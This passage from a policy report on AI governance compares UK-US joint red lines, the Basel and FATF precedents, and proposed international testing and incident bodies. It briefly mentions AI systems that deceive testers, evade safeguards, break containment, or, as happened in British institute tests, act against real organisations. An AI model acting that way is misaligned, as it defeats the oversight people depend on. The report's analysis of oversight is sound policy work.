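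The data-centre threshold is low. A data centre running at 10^17 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed on paper, so the regulator would have to license many sites that could not realistically train a frontier model alone. Licensing them would help the regulator catch developers who split a run among several sites, but it would need far more inspectors than either institute has testers.

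ControlAI's plan also includes red lines that would ban superintelligence, systems that can break out of their environments, and AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would cover the common practice of using one model to produce training data for another. Neither the UK nor the US government has adopted the plan.

In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Two years after the party won, the institute still had no regulatory powers.

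The American bills may have a better chance of passing in the next Congress. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since Democrats will have 56 seats and some Republicans also want rules. But Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto the bill. To override a veto, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, if they hold 250 House seats, 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore thinks it is more promising to attach funding for the institute to spending bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign.

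### Should testers also be regulators?

Some people think the institutes should not have enforcement powers, because a company may be more open with testers who cannot punish it. Anthropic let both institutes attack its safeguards in 2025, but its lawyers might have advised it to disclose as little as possible if the institutes could have blocked a release.

The AI Security and Innovation Act takes this reasoning a long way. Under the House Science Committee text, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company gave the institute to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer told the institute that its model gave novices dangerous help with biology, California could not act on that disclosure and would have to obtain its own evidence. A company might even go to the institute first for that reason. It is also unclear whether the protection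 would cover the institute's own test results. If it did, a red line would be very hard to enforce.

Companies that voluntarily share information with the institutes can stop doing so. The British institute lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without any change in the law. Companies can also limit what private evaluators see or stop using them. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace a government review, and that outside testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances.

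Companies can remain open with governments that have power over them. Soon after the export controls, Anthropic offered government testers expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power. It had already worked with them for nearly two years, so the shutdown was probably not the only reason. The company also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Equal treatment matters because a company has less to lose by being open if its competitors have to be open too.

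The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars and also sets the standards they must meet. That agency can test cars that are already on sale, but an institute that wants to examine an unreleased model needs the developer to hand it over. The institute therefore needs a legal right of access more than a power to ban.

Lawmakers could give the institutes that right and leave the decision to someone else. American air-crash investigators, for example, can compel companies to produce evidence, but only the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. But a reluctant company could hand over the model with little help on how to get the best out of it, so the law would also have to require technical support and records. Gottheimer's bill would meet part of this need by requiring developers to give the NSA information about a model's training,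 safety tests and deployment plans.

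## Could the two institutes set red lines jointly?

The British and American institutes could write and publish a shared red line now if their governments let them, but they could not make any developer respect it. Whether they could "set" one therefore depends on whether that means publishing a technical definition, having both governments adopt that definition as policy, or making it binding on developers.

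### Publishing, adopting and binding

To publish a definition, the institutes need scientists who can agree on a test and officials who will let them release it. They have the scientists, and their 2024 memorandum already covers shared evaluation methods and work on standards. The American institute's parent agency has also drafted guidance on measuring uplift, which could supply part of a definition for biology. Official approval is less certain, because the Trump administration has restricted what the American institute publishes. Officials might approve a general definition more readily than a verdict on an American company's model, but they could cite the institute's instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation as a reason to refuse.

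The prime minister and the president would have to decide whether to adopt the definition as policy. They would also have to announce what each government will do when a model crosses the line, such as refusing to buy it or asking the company to hold it back. They could do this without a treaty or a new law. The Seoul statement was a similar political agreement, though the ministers who signed it left the thresholds undefined. Such agreements are easy to drop. The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain about three months after signing it. The United States is also more likely to be the obstacle here, because Burnham is asking other governments for a red line, while Trump's accord with the AI companies doesn't contain one.

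Neither institute has authority over developers, so making a joint red line binding would take legislation in both countries or a treaty. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes a treaty that would let safety institutes set a compute threshold.

California's existing law could also give some legal force to a definition that the institutes only publish, without giving either institute any new power. If a company copied the definition into the safety framework that the state requires it to follow, the state could hold the company to it, at least until the company rewrote the framework.

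### Why start with two countries?

Most of the companies that build the leading closed models are American, so Congress alone could bind nearly all of them. Britain contributes much of the testing. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff. When safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding weaknesses, they listed none found by the American one. Companies choose whom to credit, so this doesn't prove that the American institute found nothing.

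Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told a Bloomberg columnist that there should be a range of evaluators and that the British institute would be "a good candidate". The column, which Mint republished in September 2026, argues that a state-funded body in London has no commercial conflict of interest and is some distance from Silicon Valley.

Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small at first. A good test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons has to cover the steps that amateurs find hardest, so the test itself would be useful to an attacker. Britain and the United States already exchange secret intelligence and could share such a test with each other. Circulating it among all the members of the United Nations would be much riskier. The two institutes' staff also work in the same language, which matters when a verdict depends on a word like "substantially"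 or on the exact wording of a prompt.

Two governments could also agree faster than a larger group, because they only have to persuade each other and can deal with other governments' objections later. Britain and the United States have done this before in banking.

### The 1987 agreement on bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but also makes its loans more expensive. In the early 1980s many American banks had too little. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* (2000), the nine largest had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not keep up the payments on their debts.

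Congress wanted stricter capital requirements, but American banks complained that these would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks. American banks had to keep capital of at least 6% of their assets and Japanese banks only about 2%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*. An American bank therefore needed $6 million of capital to make a $100 million loan, while a Japanese bank needed $2 million. Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

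The natural place to negotiate a common capital standard was the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries met. In 1984 Paul Volcker, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, raised the matter with the central bank governors who oversaw the committee. He suggested a common minimum of 5%, which they rejected, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a chapter on the history of these rules. The committee kept comparing national definitions of capital, which differed so much that the same percentage meant different things in different countries.

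The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal on capital adequacy on 8 January 1987, after three months of bilateral talks in Washington and London, according to the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987). They could build on existing work, since Britain already used a similar system, American regulators had published a proposal a year earlier, and the Basel Committee had done work that both sides used.

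The proposal weighted each kind of asset by its risk. It also counted promises that didn't appear on a bank's balance sheet, such as letters of credit, by converting them into equivalent loans.

| What the bank holds | Amount | Loan equivalent | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20m | $20m | 0% | $0 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | $40m | $40m | 25% | $10m |
| Loans to companies | $100m | $100m | 100% | $100m |
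| Commercial letters of credit for companies | $10m | $5m | 100% | $5m |

The weighted amounts add up to $115 million. If the bank has $6.9 million of capital, its ratio is 6.9 ÷ 115, or 6%. The older American method divided capital by all the assets on the balance sheet, which would give the same bank a ratio of 6.9 ÷ 160, or about 4.3%. Regulators could not have settled whether 5% was enough until they agreed which calculation to use.

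The negotiators therefore agreed on the measure but put off setting the number. Their proposal provided for a common minimum ratio, which the three American bank regulators said in a joint press release they were not yet establishing (OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve, 1987). They and the Bank of England invited comments until 16 April and planned to consider them jointly.

The two countries also allowed some differences between their rules. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) weighted a British bank's loans to local authorities at 25% and an American bank's general loans to state and local governments at 50%. The OCC, which supervises national banks, and the FDIC, which insures deposits, objected to giving long-term government bonds a higher weight than short-term ones. The proposal kept the higher weight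 and recorded their dissent in a footnote.

This is a useful model for the institutes, which could also agree on a measure before agreeing on a cut-off, allow a few national differences, and publish their disagreements instead of waiting to resolve them all.

### How two countries moved the others

A week after the announcement, a Treasury minister, Ian Stewart, told Parliament that talks with supervisors in Europe and Japan had begun. He thought it was too early to say what would come next, according to Hansard's *International banking supervision*. Japan joined the agreement later that year, and the Basel Committee settled on a common framework in December. The central bank governors adopted it in 1988 as the Basel Accord, which required capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard.

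Britain and the United States could put pressure on other countries because they controlled access to London and New York. A bank that wanted to be a major international lender had to operate in both cities, and Japanese banks feared that supervisors there would shut them out if they failed to meet the new ratio. Banks also lend to one another constantly, and a bank from a country with looser rules might look like a riskier borrower. Most countries therefore had more to lose by holding out than by following.

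Japan still got a concession for joining. Its banks owned many shares that had risen in value, and in September 1987 the British and American regulators agreed that the banks could count 45% of those unrealised gains towards their capital. This weakened the standard where it later mattered most, because much of that capital disappeared when Japanese share prices collapsed in 1990.

Scholars dispute why the other countries agreed. Kapstein's *Between power and purpose* (1992) credits British and American political power and a purpose the two countries shared. Oatley and Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the accord brought no joint gains. On their account, Japan agreed only after the United States had used its market power to rule out the status quo.

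*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* reports that the historian Alexis Drach gives European governments a larger role. Most of them already wanted stronger banks and more uniform rules within Europe. The Basel Committee's own account, the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, likewise emphasises the members' resolve to halt the decline in capital, which the G10 governors backed.

If Drach is right, a two-country agreement on AI could speed up a wider one when other governments already want roughly the same thing. If Oatley and Nabors are right, it could work when the two countries can penalize others for refusing. The timing suggests that the bilateral deal at least sped things up, since the committee had worked on the problem for about three years without an agreement and reached one 11 months after the announcement. But the timing doesn't show whether the other countries would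 have agreed without the deal.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Britain has no hold over AI comparable to the one it had over banking in 1987, when it controlled one of the two financial centres that mattered. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and the other leading Western developers are mostly in the United States. British customers are valuable, but a developer would lose much less by launching late in Britain, or not at all, than a big bank would have lost by staying out of London. Britain would contribute its testers to the partnership, but nearly all of the control over companies would come from the United States.

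The two central banks also already supervised banks, so once they agreed on a ratio, the Bank of England could apply it to the banks it authorised without asking for their consent. The institutes would be agreeing on a measure for companies that neither supervises.

China is a harder case than Japan was. Japan was an ally whose banks needed to do business in New York. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't need a branch in Britain or the United States, because people there can download the model. The closest equivalent to access to New York's banking market may be access to advanced chips, but the United States already restricts their sale to China. It could offer to relax those restrictions in return for cooperation, which would be a very different bargain from the one in 1987.

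Market pressure might even work against red lines. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) distinguishes between market and political pressure as ways financial rules spread, and both mattered in the 1980s. Capital rules spread partly because banks gained from looking safe. Rules against money laundering did not spread this way, because a country with strong banking secrecy could attract the business that stricter countries turned away. The United States and its allies had to create a separate body in 1989, the Financial Action Task Force, to pressure governments that held out.

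An AI red line is probably more like the money-laundering rules than the capital ratio. A developer that ignores it saves months of testing and can sell a more capable model, and most customers won't notice whether that model could also help someone make a virus. Some customers will care, especially banks, hospitals and governments, so reputation would still give developers some reason to comply. But a British-American line is unlikely to spread by itself as the capital ratio did.

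American banks objected to stricter rules that their foreign competitors could ignore, and Congress required an international agreement before the rules could be tightened. AI companies now make much the same complaint, as Anthropic did when it weakened its promise to stop. A joint red line would answer part of that complaint, because it would cover Anthropic's American competitors but not its Chinese ones.

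### One red line from start to finish

One example is a joint red line on AI help with biological weapons. The procedure and numbers below are invented, but each step uses something the institutes or other researchers have already tried or proposed.

The institutes first define a red line that bars companies from releasing any model that, with its safeguards switched off, raises a novice's chance of completing a set of laboratory tasks by more than five percentage points. The tasks are harmless but need the same skills as the dangerous work. A novice is an adult who has not studied biology since school. The participants have eight weeks, and the testers compare them with a group that has the internet but no AI. Because the safeguards are off, a company cannot pass by promising that the model will refuse.

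Next, the institutes need a common test. A human trial would directly measure whether a model crosses the line, but it would have to be large. If 5% of the comparison group succeed, the institutes need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. Nobody could run a trial of the required size before every release, so the institutes would run one occasionally and use it to calibrate a faster test of written questions and software tasks. If the trial suggested that models scoring below 60% on the faster test stay within the limit, 60% would become the working cut-off until a new trial showed it was wrong. The institutes would keep the questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

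Each institute then runs the fast test by itself. They fix the number of attempts, the token limit and the software tools in writing beforehand, because a British score rose in 2024 even though the model had not changed. Neither sees the other's result until both have recorded their own. They also need to receive the model at the same time, but the White House prefers to see new models first, which could prevent this.

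The institutes might disagree about whether a model has crossed a red line. The table compares three possible rules for such cases, assuming that each institute has a 10% chance of being wrong about any given model and that their mistakes are independent.

| When the company must hold the model back | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| If either institute finds it over the line | 1% | 19% |
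| Only if both find it over the line | 19% | 1% |
| If both do, or if one does and a third laboratory agrees | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The institutes would disagree on 18% of models, so they would need a tie-breaker fairly often. A third laboratory gives the best balance, provided the company waits for its result. The Canadian or Australian institute might take this role, since both already work with the British one. But the figures overstate how well all three rules work, because the two institutes will tend to miss the same models if they use the same poor method of drawing out a model's abilities. In the worst case, where they always make the same mistakes, they would miss 10% of dangerous models under any of the rules.

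If the model crosses the red line, the institutes send a joint notice within two days to the company, the Cabinet Office and the US commerce secretary. The notice gives the scores, the margin of error and any dissent, but leaves out details that would help an attacker. The institutes could do this today if their agreements with the company allowed them to share the results.

In the last step, the company should have to hold the model back until a new version passes, but existing powers are not enough to enforce this. A British minister can ask for it but cannot order it. An American official could demand an export licence, as Lutnick did in June, but that wouldn't stop sales to Americans. The procedure also depends on the company handing over the model, so a developer that expects to fail can decline the test.

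Lawmakers would have to require companies to submit the model and wait for the verdict. Until then, the two governments could announce weaker consequences in advance, such as publishing the finding, refusing to buy the model for government use and warning other governments about it. This might well persuade a company with large public contracts to comply, but it would put less pressure on a company that gives its weights away and has no such contracts to lose.

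### Objections to a two-country start

**A joint red line has no legitimacy beyond two states.** Gabriel Accascina, a former official at the UN Development Programme, asks why two countries should have this kind of safety assurance when the other 191 do not. He points out that the White House alone decided which organisations could use Anthropic's strongest model after the June shutdown, although people everywhere would feel the effects. A joint red line could make this worse if it let two governments decide which models everyone else may have.

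The reply is that each government may already restrict companies under its own authority, and that a ban on dangerous releases would also protect people in other countries. But those countries could lose benefits too, since one with few virologists might have wanted the model for its own vaccine research. The 1987 regulators asked for comments before settling anything and openly hoped that other countries would follow. The institutes could do the same, and could invite other countries' testers to check their results. This would make a two-country red line more acceptable as a first draft, but it would not give Britain and the United States a mandate to decide the final version.

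**Britain depends on American access.** If the White House again asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute, as it reportedly did in September 2026, the joint procedure would stop when both institutes needed the model. The two governments could write simultaneous access into their agreement, but Britain could do little to enforce it. Britain's best protection is that American officials have reason to want the findings of its institute, which is the larger of the two, and companies have reason to want the institute's help with their safeguards. The institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. Still, Britain would be the junior partner, and this objection is the hardest of the four to answer.

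The White House controls the American institute and removed one of its directors after four days. Officials who dislike a result could delay it or keep it secret. Having each institute run its own test offers some protection, because political pressure in Washington would not change the score recorded in London. The British would also see any gap between the two scores and could publish their own result if the agreement allowed it. However, the British institute is not independent of politics either, because it is part of the Cabinet Office.

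A government can also lose interest in a standard it helped create. The Basel Committee has replaced the 1988 accord with stricter rules, now known as Basel III. Davies (2025) describes an increasingly obvious American break from those rules, even though the American members had just backed a statement calling for all countries to implement them in full.

**A weak red line gives developers permission to go right up to it.** Something similar happened after the 1988 Basel accord on bank capital. Oatley points out that a loan to a heavily indebted start-up required as much capital as a loan to one of the safest corporations, so banks had a reason to prefer the start-up, which paid more interest. Banks also moved their better loans off their books to reduce the capital they needed. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the securities they used for this came to more than a quarter of the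 total assets of the ten largest American banks. He concludes that the accord may have made banks less safe. An AI developer could similarly train a model to score 59% on a test with a cut-off of 60%, then tell customers that two governments had approved it.

The 1987 proposal partly addressed this problem by having supervisors set a confidential ratio for each bank, based on its strengths and weaknesses, in addition to the published minimum. The Bank of England expected most banks' ratios to be significantly higher than the minimum. The institutes could similarly publish one red line for all developers and set a lower, private warning level for each, with the lowest levels for companies with poor security. A company that didn't know its exact warning level would find it harder to aim just below it.

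The institutes would also need to revise the line quickly. By 2000, governments were deadlocked over changes to the Basel rules because each change would favour some countries' banks over others, and Germany had delayed publication of the proposals to protect its own banks' advantages. The institutes could avoid some of this delay by giving each version an expiry date, perhaps a year after publication. If they failed to agree on a replacement, the old cut-off would tighten automatically, so a government could not weaken the line just by stalling.

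## How would an international standards body work?

An international standards body could write common rules, check whether each country has made them law, and leave enforcement to national authorities and trading partners. This could extend the rules to a developer in Beijing, where a red line set jointly by Britain and the United States would not be binding and neither country can send inspectors. Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed such a body in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope that China and the United States will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but he thinks governments could set up a standards body within months.

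### Trager's design

Leaders or ministers would found the body with a declaration at a summit, so no parliament would have to ratify a treaty. Burnham's Manchester Compact could become such a declaration. He hopes the G20 countries will unite around common AI standards at their November 2027 summit, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on a Politico report. Few people know what form the compact will take.

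Members would then adopt standards together. Trager's examples include a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and a requirement that companies accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations. Countries would also have to make sure that recursive self-improvement happens only under strict oversight and that people can stop it. Members would still have to define what counts as a serious risk and as strict oversight, the same drafting problem the Beijing scientists left open.

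Each government would write the standards into its own law, and the body's staff would assess the country instead of its companies. They could do much of this by reading public laws. For example, they could check US statutes and executive orders to see whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents. To find out what companies actually do, they could get data from the cloud firms that supply frontier developers with computing power, and from developers that agree to share it directly.

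The body would certify the countries that meet its standards and publicly name those that don't. Members would then trade in AI only with countries that pass. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and they could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Germany could do the same with optical equipment, South Korea with memory, and Japan and Taiwan with chipmaking materials.

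An earlier version of the plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail on what the national laws might contain. It proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries if they licensed large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and large data centres. Its example thresholds were 10^24 FLOP for a training run and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, so a developer without a licence would struggle to find anywhere to train.

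These two thresholds leave a gap. On paper, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 10^18 operations per second and could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, they would need about a month. A data centre with 500 chips would need no licence but could finish the same run in two months. Regulators would therefore have to lower the threshold for data centres or rely on developers to apply for their own licences.

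### Why countries might join

A country has a financial reason to join if staying out would cost it more than meeting the standards:

s × V > c

Here V is what the country gains each year from foreign trade in AI, s is the share of that trade that is with members, and c is the yearly cost of meeting the standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $10 billion and c is $2 billion. If members account for 15% of the trade, staying out costs the country $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion cost of meeting the standards, so it stays out. If another large economy joins and the share rises to 25%, staying out costs $2.5 billion and the country is better off joining.

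Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive to the remaining countries, so the founders could start with a small group as long as it included some big markets. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left, others could follow, which would weaken the trade restrictions or end the arrangement.

They also suggest a way to stop members from leaving enforcement to each other. A country would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, and it would risk losing its certificate if it later kept selling chips to an uncertified country. Punishing a violation, which usually takes political will, would become the default, and governments would need political will to avoid it. They concede that it would be harder to get governments to agree to this stricter version.

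### The Financial Action Task Force

Both proposals borrow heavily from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that pressures governments to stop money laundering. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40 and includes every major financial centre, according to Trager.

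The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well the authorities apply them. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Its members must apply extra checks to transactions involving blacklisted countries.

Private banks supply most of the pressure. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the banking relationships it needs to process dollar payments. Many banks find it safer to leave a blacklisted country than to examine every customer there, although the FATF does not order them to leave. Greylisted countries face higher costs and lose investment, while blacklisted ones lose most of their access to the global financial system.

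Trager considers the task force particularly effective at changing how states behave. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, which suggests that governments take the lists seriously. But a government that wants to get off a list can pass a law against money laundering and then prosecute nobody. Partly to catch this, the reviewers also judge what each country's system achieves in practice, using 11 "immediate outcomes". Even good marks on those would not show how much money laundering had fallen, because criminals hide it.

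In a 2022 study, Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Trager and colleagues cite the study because agreements with a trade component did much better. But governments may be more willing to comply with agreements that bring them trade, so the study is only weak evidence that trade penalties would make a safety rule work.

An AI body would need its own version of the outcome tests. Its reviewers might ask how many models the national regulator examined last year, how often it delayed a release, and whether its staff could have detected a dangerous model. They could not answer these questions just by reading the country's laws. If a regulator never delayed a release, it might have been negligent, or the companies it oversees might have built nothing dangerous.

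The FATF's method also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. When a bank leaves a blacklisted country, honest businesses there lose their accounts too. If members of an AI body stopped selling models to a listed country, its hospitals might lose a diagnostic tool because its government had failed to regulate one developer. The penalty also does little to a government that is already isolated, such as North Korea's, which has been on the blacklist for more than a decade.

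Trager also admires the task force's speed. It adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he wants an AI body to update its standards as promptly after an incident. That would be much faster than the Basel Committee's revisions. But each country then has to change its own law, which can take much longer, and a model may be out of date by then.

### How aviation does it

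The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. It publishes each country's level of compliance but cannot ground an aircraft. National regulators act on ICAO's standards instead. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of them, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

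ICAO also helps countries pass its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there to fix a significant safety concern. Trager and colleagues propose similar help with AI. A country without its own testers could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would remain responsible for punishing them. Without this help, a small country might fail its assessment for lack of staff.

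The FAA's power to exclude airlines works well because officials can see an aircraft arrive. AI is much harder to stop at a border. The 2023 proposal would have members ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Members could probably enforce export controls on advanced chips better, since chips are physical objects and only a few companies make them.

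Aviation and banking also have rules that governments can discuss fairly openly, but the people who set an AI standard may need to know a company's secrets. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. But if the developer's government explained why, it might give the method away to rivals. According to the 2023 paper, the government could recommend the lower number without giving its reasons, though this would be less persuasive.

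The United States would be an awkward member, because its federal rules on testing and incident reports still have little legal force. Other members could hardly stop buying American chips and models, so they would probably have to write standards that the United States already meets or give it a long time to comply. Trager thinks the United States and China are both likely to join, especially if their trading partners do. However, The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration totally rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

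The 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could meet every standard and still let its military or intelligence services build a model that companies are banned from building.

### Hassabis's testing body

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes testing the models themselves. Under the plan, the United States would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

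The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that met certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", while weaker models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. The company that made a frontier model would share it with the body for up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests involving national security.

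At first, companies would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis proposes updating the tests often, perhaps every three months to begin with, and eventually having the body write its own secret ones. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

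A verdict on a particular model is more directly useful for enforcing a red line than an assessment of a country's laws. A month is probably long enough for automated hacking tests, but it may be too short for a trial in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory. A developer could also avoid submitting a model by saying that it fell below the benchmark thresholds, so the body would need authority to run the benchmarks itself.

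Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be operating "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*. Nguyen and colleagues note that, three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. But the accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September lets each company choose its own outside evaluator.

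Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, would skip the voluntary stage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the day it opens. A company with a dangerous model then could not decline the test. But an agency that could block releases before its tests were reliable might stop a harmless model, or clear a dangerous one and give customers false confidence. A voluntary period would let testers find such mistakes while less depended on the results.

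Hassabis hopes that his plan, which starts in America, will lead to shared international standards, but he doesn't describe how foreign governments would help to write them. Until those governments took part, a country whose hospitals and banks relied on American models would depend on tests it had no say in.

### Altman's forum and the scientists' register

In the Financial Times, Altman proposed an international forum that would certify countries, as Trager's body would, but under US leadership. Axios compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Altman and two other founders of OpenAI had called for an "IAEA" for superintelligence in 2023. American leadership might make the US government more willing to take part, but it would give China an obvious reason to refuse certification.

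In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter asking for a body with a narrower job. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. The body would keep a register of serious security incidents and set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Developers would initially have to keep frontier models "air-gapped" (disconnected from outside networks) and accept independent oversight.

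The scientists partly agree with LeCun that bad engineering caused the summer's break-ins. Their letter calls some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But they conclude that developers need common rules because voluntary promises have not been enough, and LeCun did not sign the letter. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

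BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* describes a plan in which developers would report every security incident where containment failed, and the body would eventually publish the reports. Other developers could then fix the same weakness before their own agents found it. Government testers should report too, since the British institute's agents also acted against real organisations during tests. This is the easiest of these proposals to adopt, because governments could start a register of incidents without agreeing on which models are too dangerous to build.

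The body's main problem would be getting developers to report flaws. A developer that reports every flaw looks more careless than one that reports none, and a company in a country with no legal duty to report has a strong incentive not to. Participants would need to trust that nobody would treat a long list of reports as proof of bad practice. They would also have to withhold technical details until everyone affected had fixed the flaw.

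Governments might combine several of these ideas. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and collect incident reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by contrast, predicted that several overlapping institutions would share the work of governing AI. For example, an American body could test models, while an international one certified countries and a third kept the register. Separate bodies could start sooner, but a company or country that disliked one body's rules might look for easier ones elsewhere.

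### A Chinese model that fails the standard

Suppose a company in China has trained a model that would give a novice far more help with a biological weapon than the standard allows. It offers the model through its website and plans to publish the weights in two weeks. China has no law against the release and is not certified. The company doesn't want foreign testers to examine the model.

| Proposal | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
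|---|---|---|
| Trager's standards body | Members can threaten to withhold chips and cloud services, or offer them if China changes its law | Members can carry out the threat and ban products built on the model |
| Hassabis's testing body | Staff can test the online version, but the company can ignore the result | Staff can test the weights and, once the rules are mandatory, bar deployment in the United States |
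| Altman's forum | It can withhold certification, if China cares about getting it | It can continue to do so |
| The scientists' body | It can set containment rules for the company's tests, if China enforces them | It can record later containment failures, but not prevent downloads |

Since nobody can recall published weights, the best chance of stopping the release is during those two weeks, and only the Chinese government could order the company to wait. Trager's proposed body is the most promising of the four because it gives that government a reason to act. But its staff would assess China's whole regulatory system, which could take months, so a threat of listing is more likely to affect the next model than this one.

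The strength of the threat depends on what China still has to lose. US Commerce Department rules issued in mid-November 2026 already require exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Other members could add restrictions on chipmaking equipment and materials. But the United States already withholds so much that an offer to relax its controls might achieve more than a threat.

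Members could do more if the company had trained its model on chips rented from a data centre in a member country. Jacob Helberg, a senior US official, said of AI chips that "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question", because someone on the other side of the world may be using it. The data centre's operator could have reported the training run or refused to host it, which would have given members a chance to act before the model existed. They would have had no such chance if the company had used its own chips in China.

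The standards body Hassabis proposes could respond faster. His framework could cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. The body's staff might assess the model before its weights were released, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and warn governments while there was still time to put pressure on Beijing. Even if the warnings didn't stop the release, hospitals and companies that make synthetic DNA could prepare for it.

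A ban on deployment in the United States would mostly affect people who obey the law. American cloud companies would stop offering the model, and businesses would have to replace it in their products. A terrorist who had downloaded it could keep using it. The ban could still matter to a developer that hoped to sell a paid version to Americans, but it would matter much less to one that earned its money in China.

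LaForge and Orr, writing for Project Syndicate, would back such a rule with access to a larger market. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, to require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A developer that wanted customers abroad would then lose more by releasing a model that failed these checks. A developer that only wanted people to download its model would still have little reason to comply.

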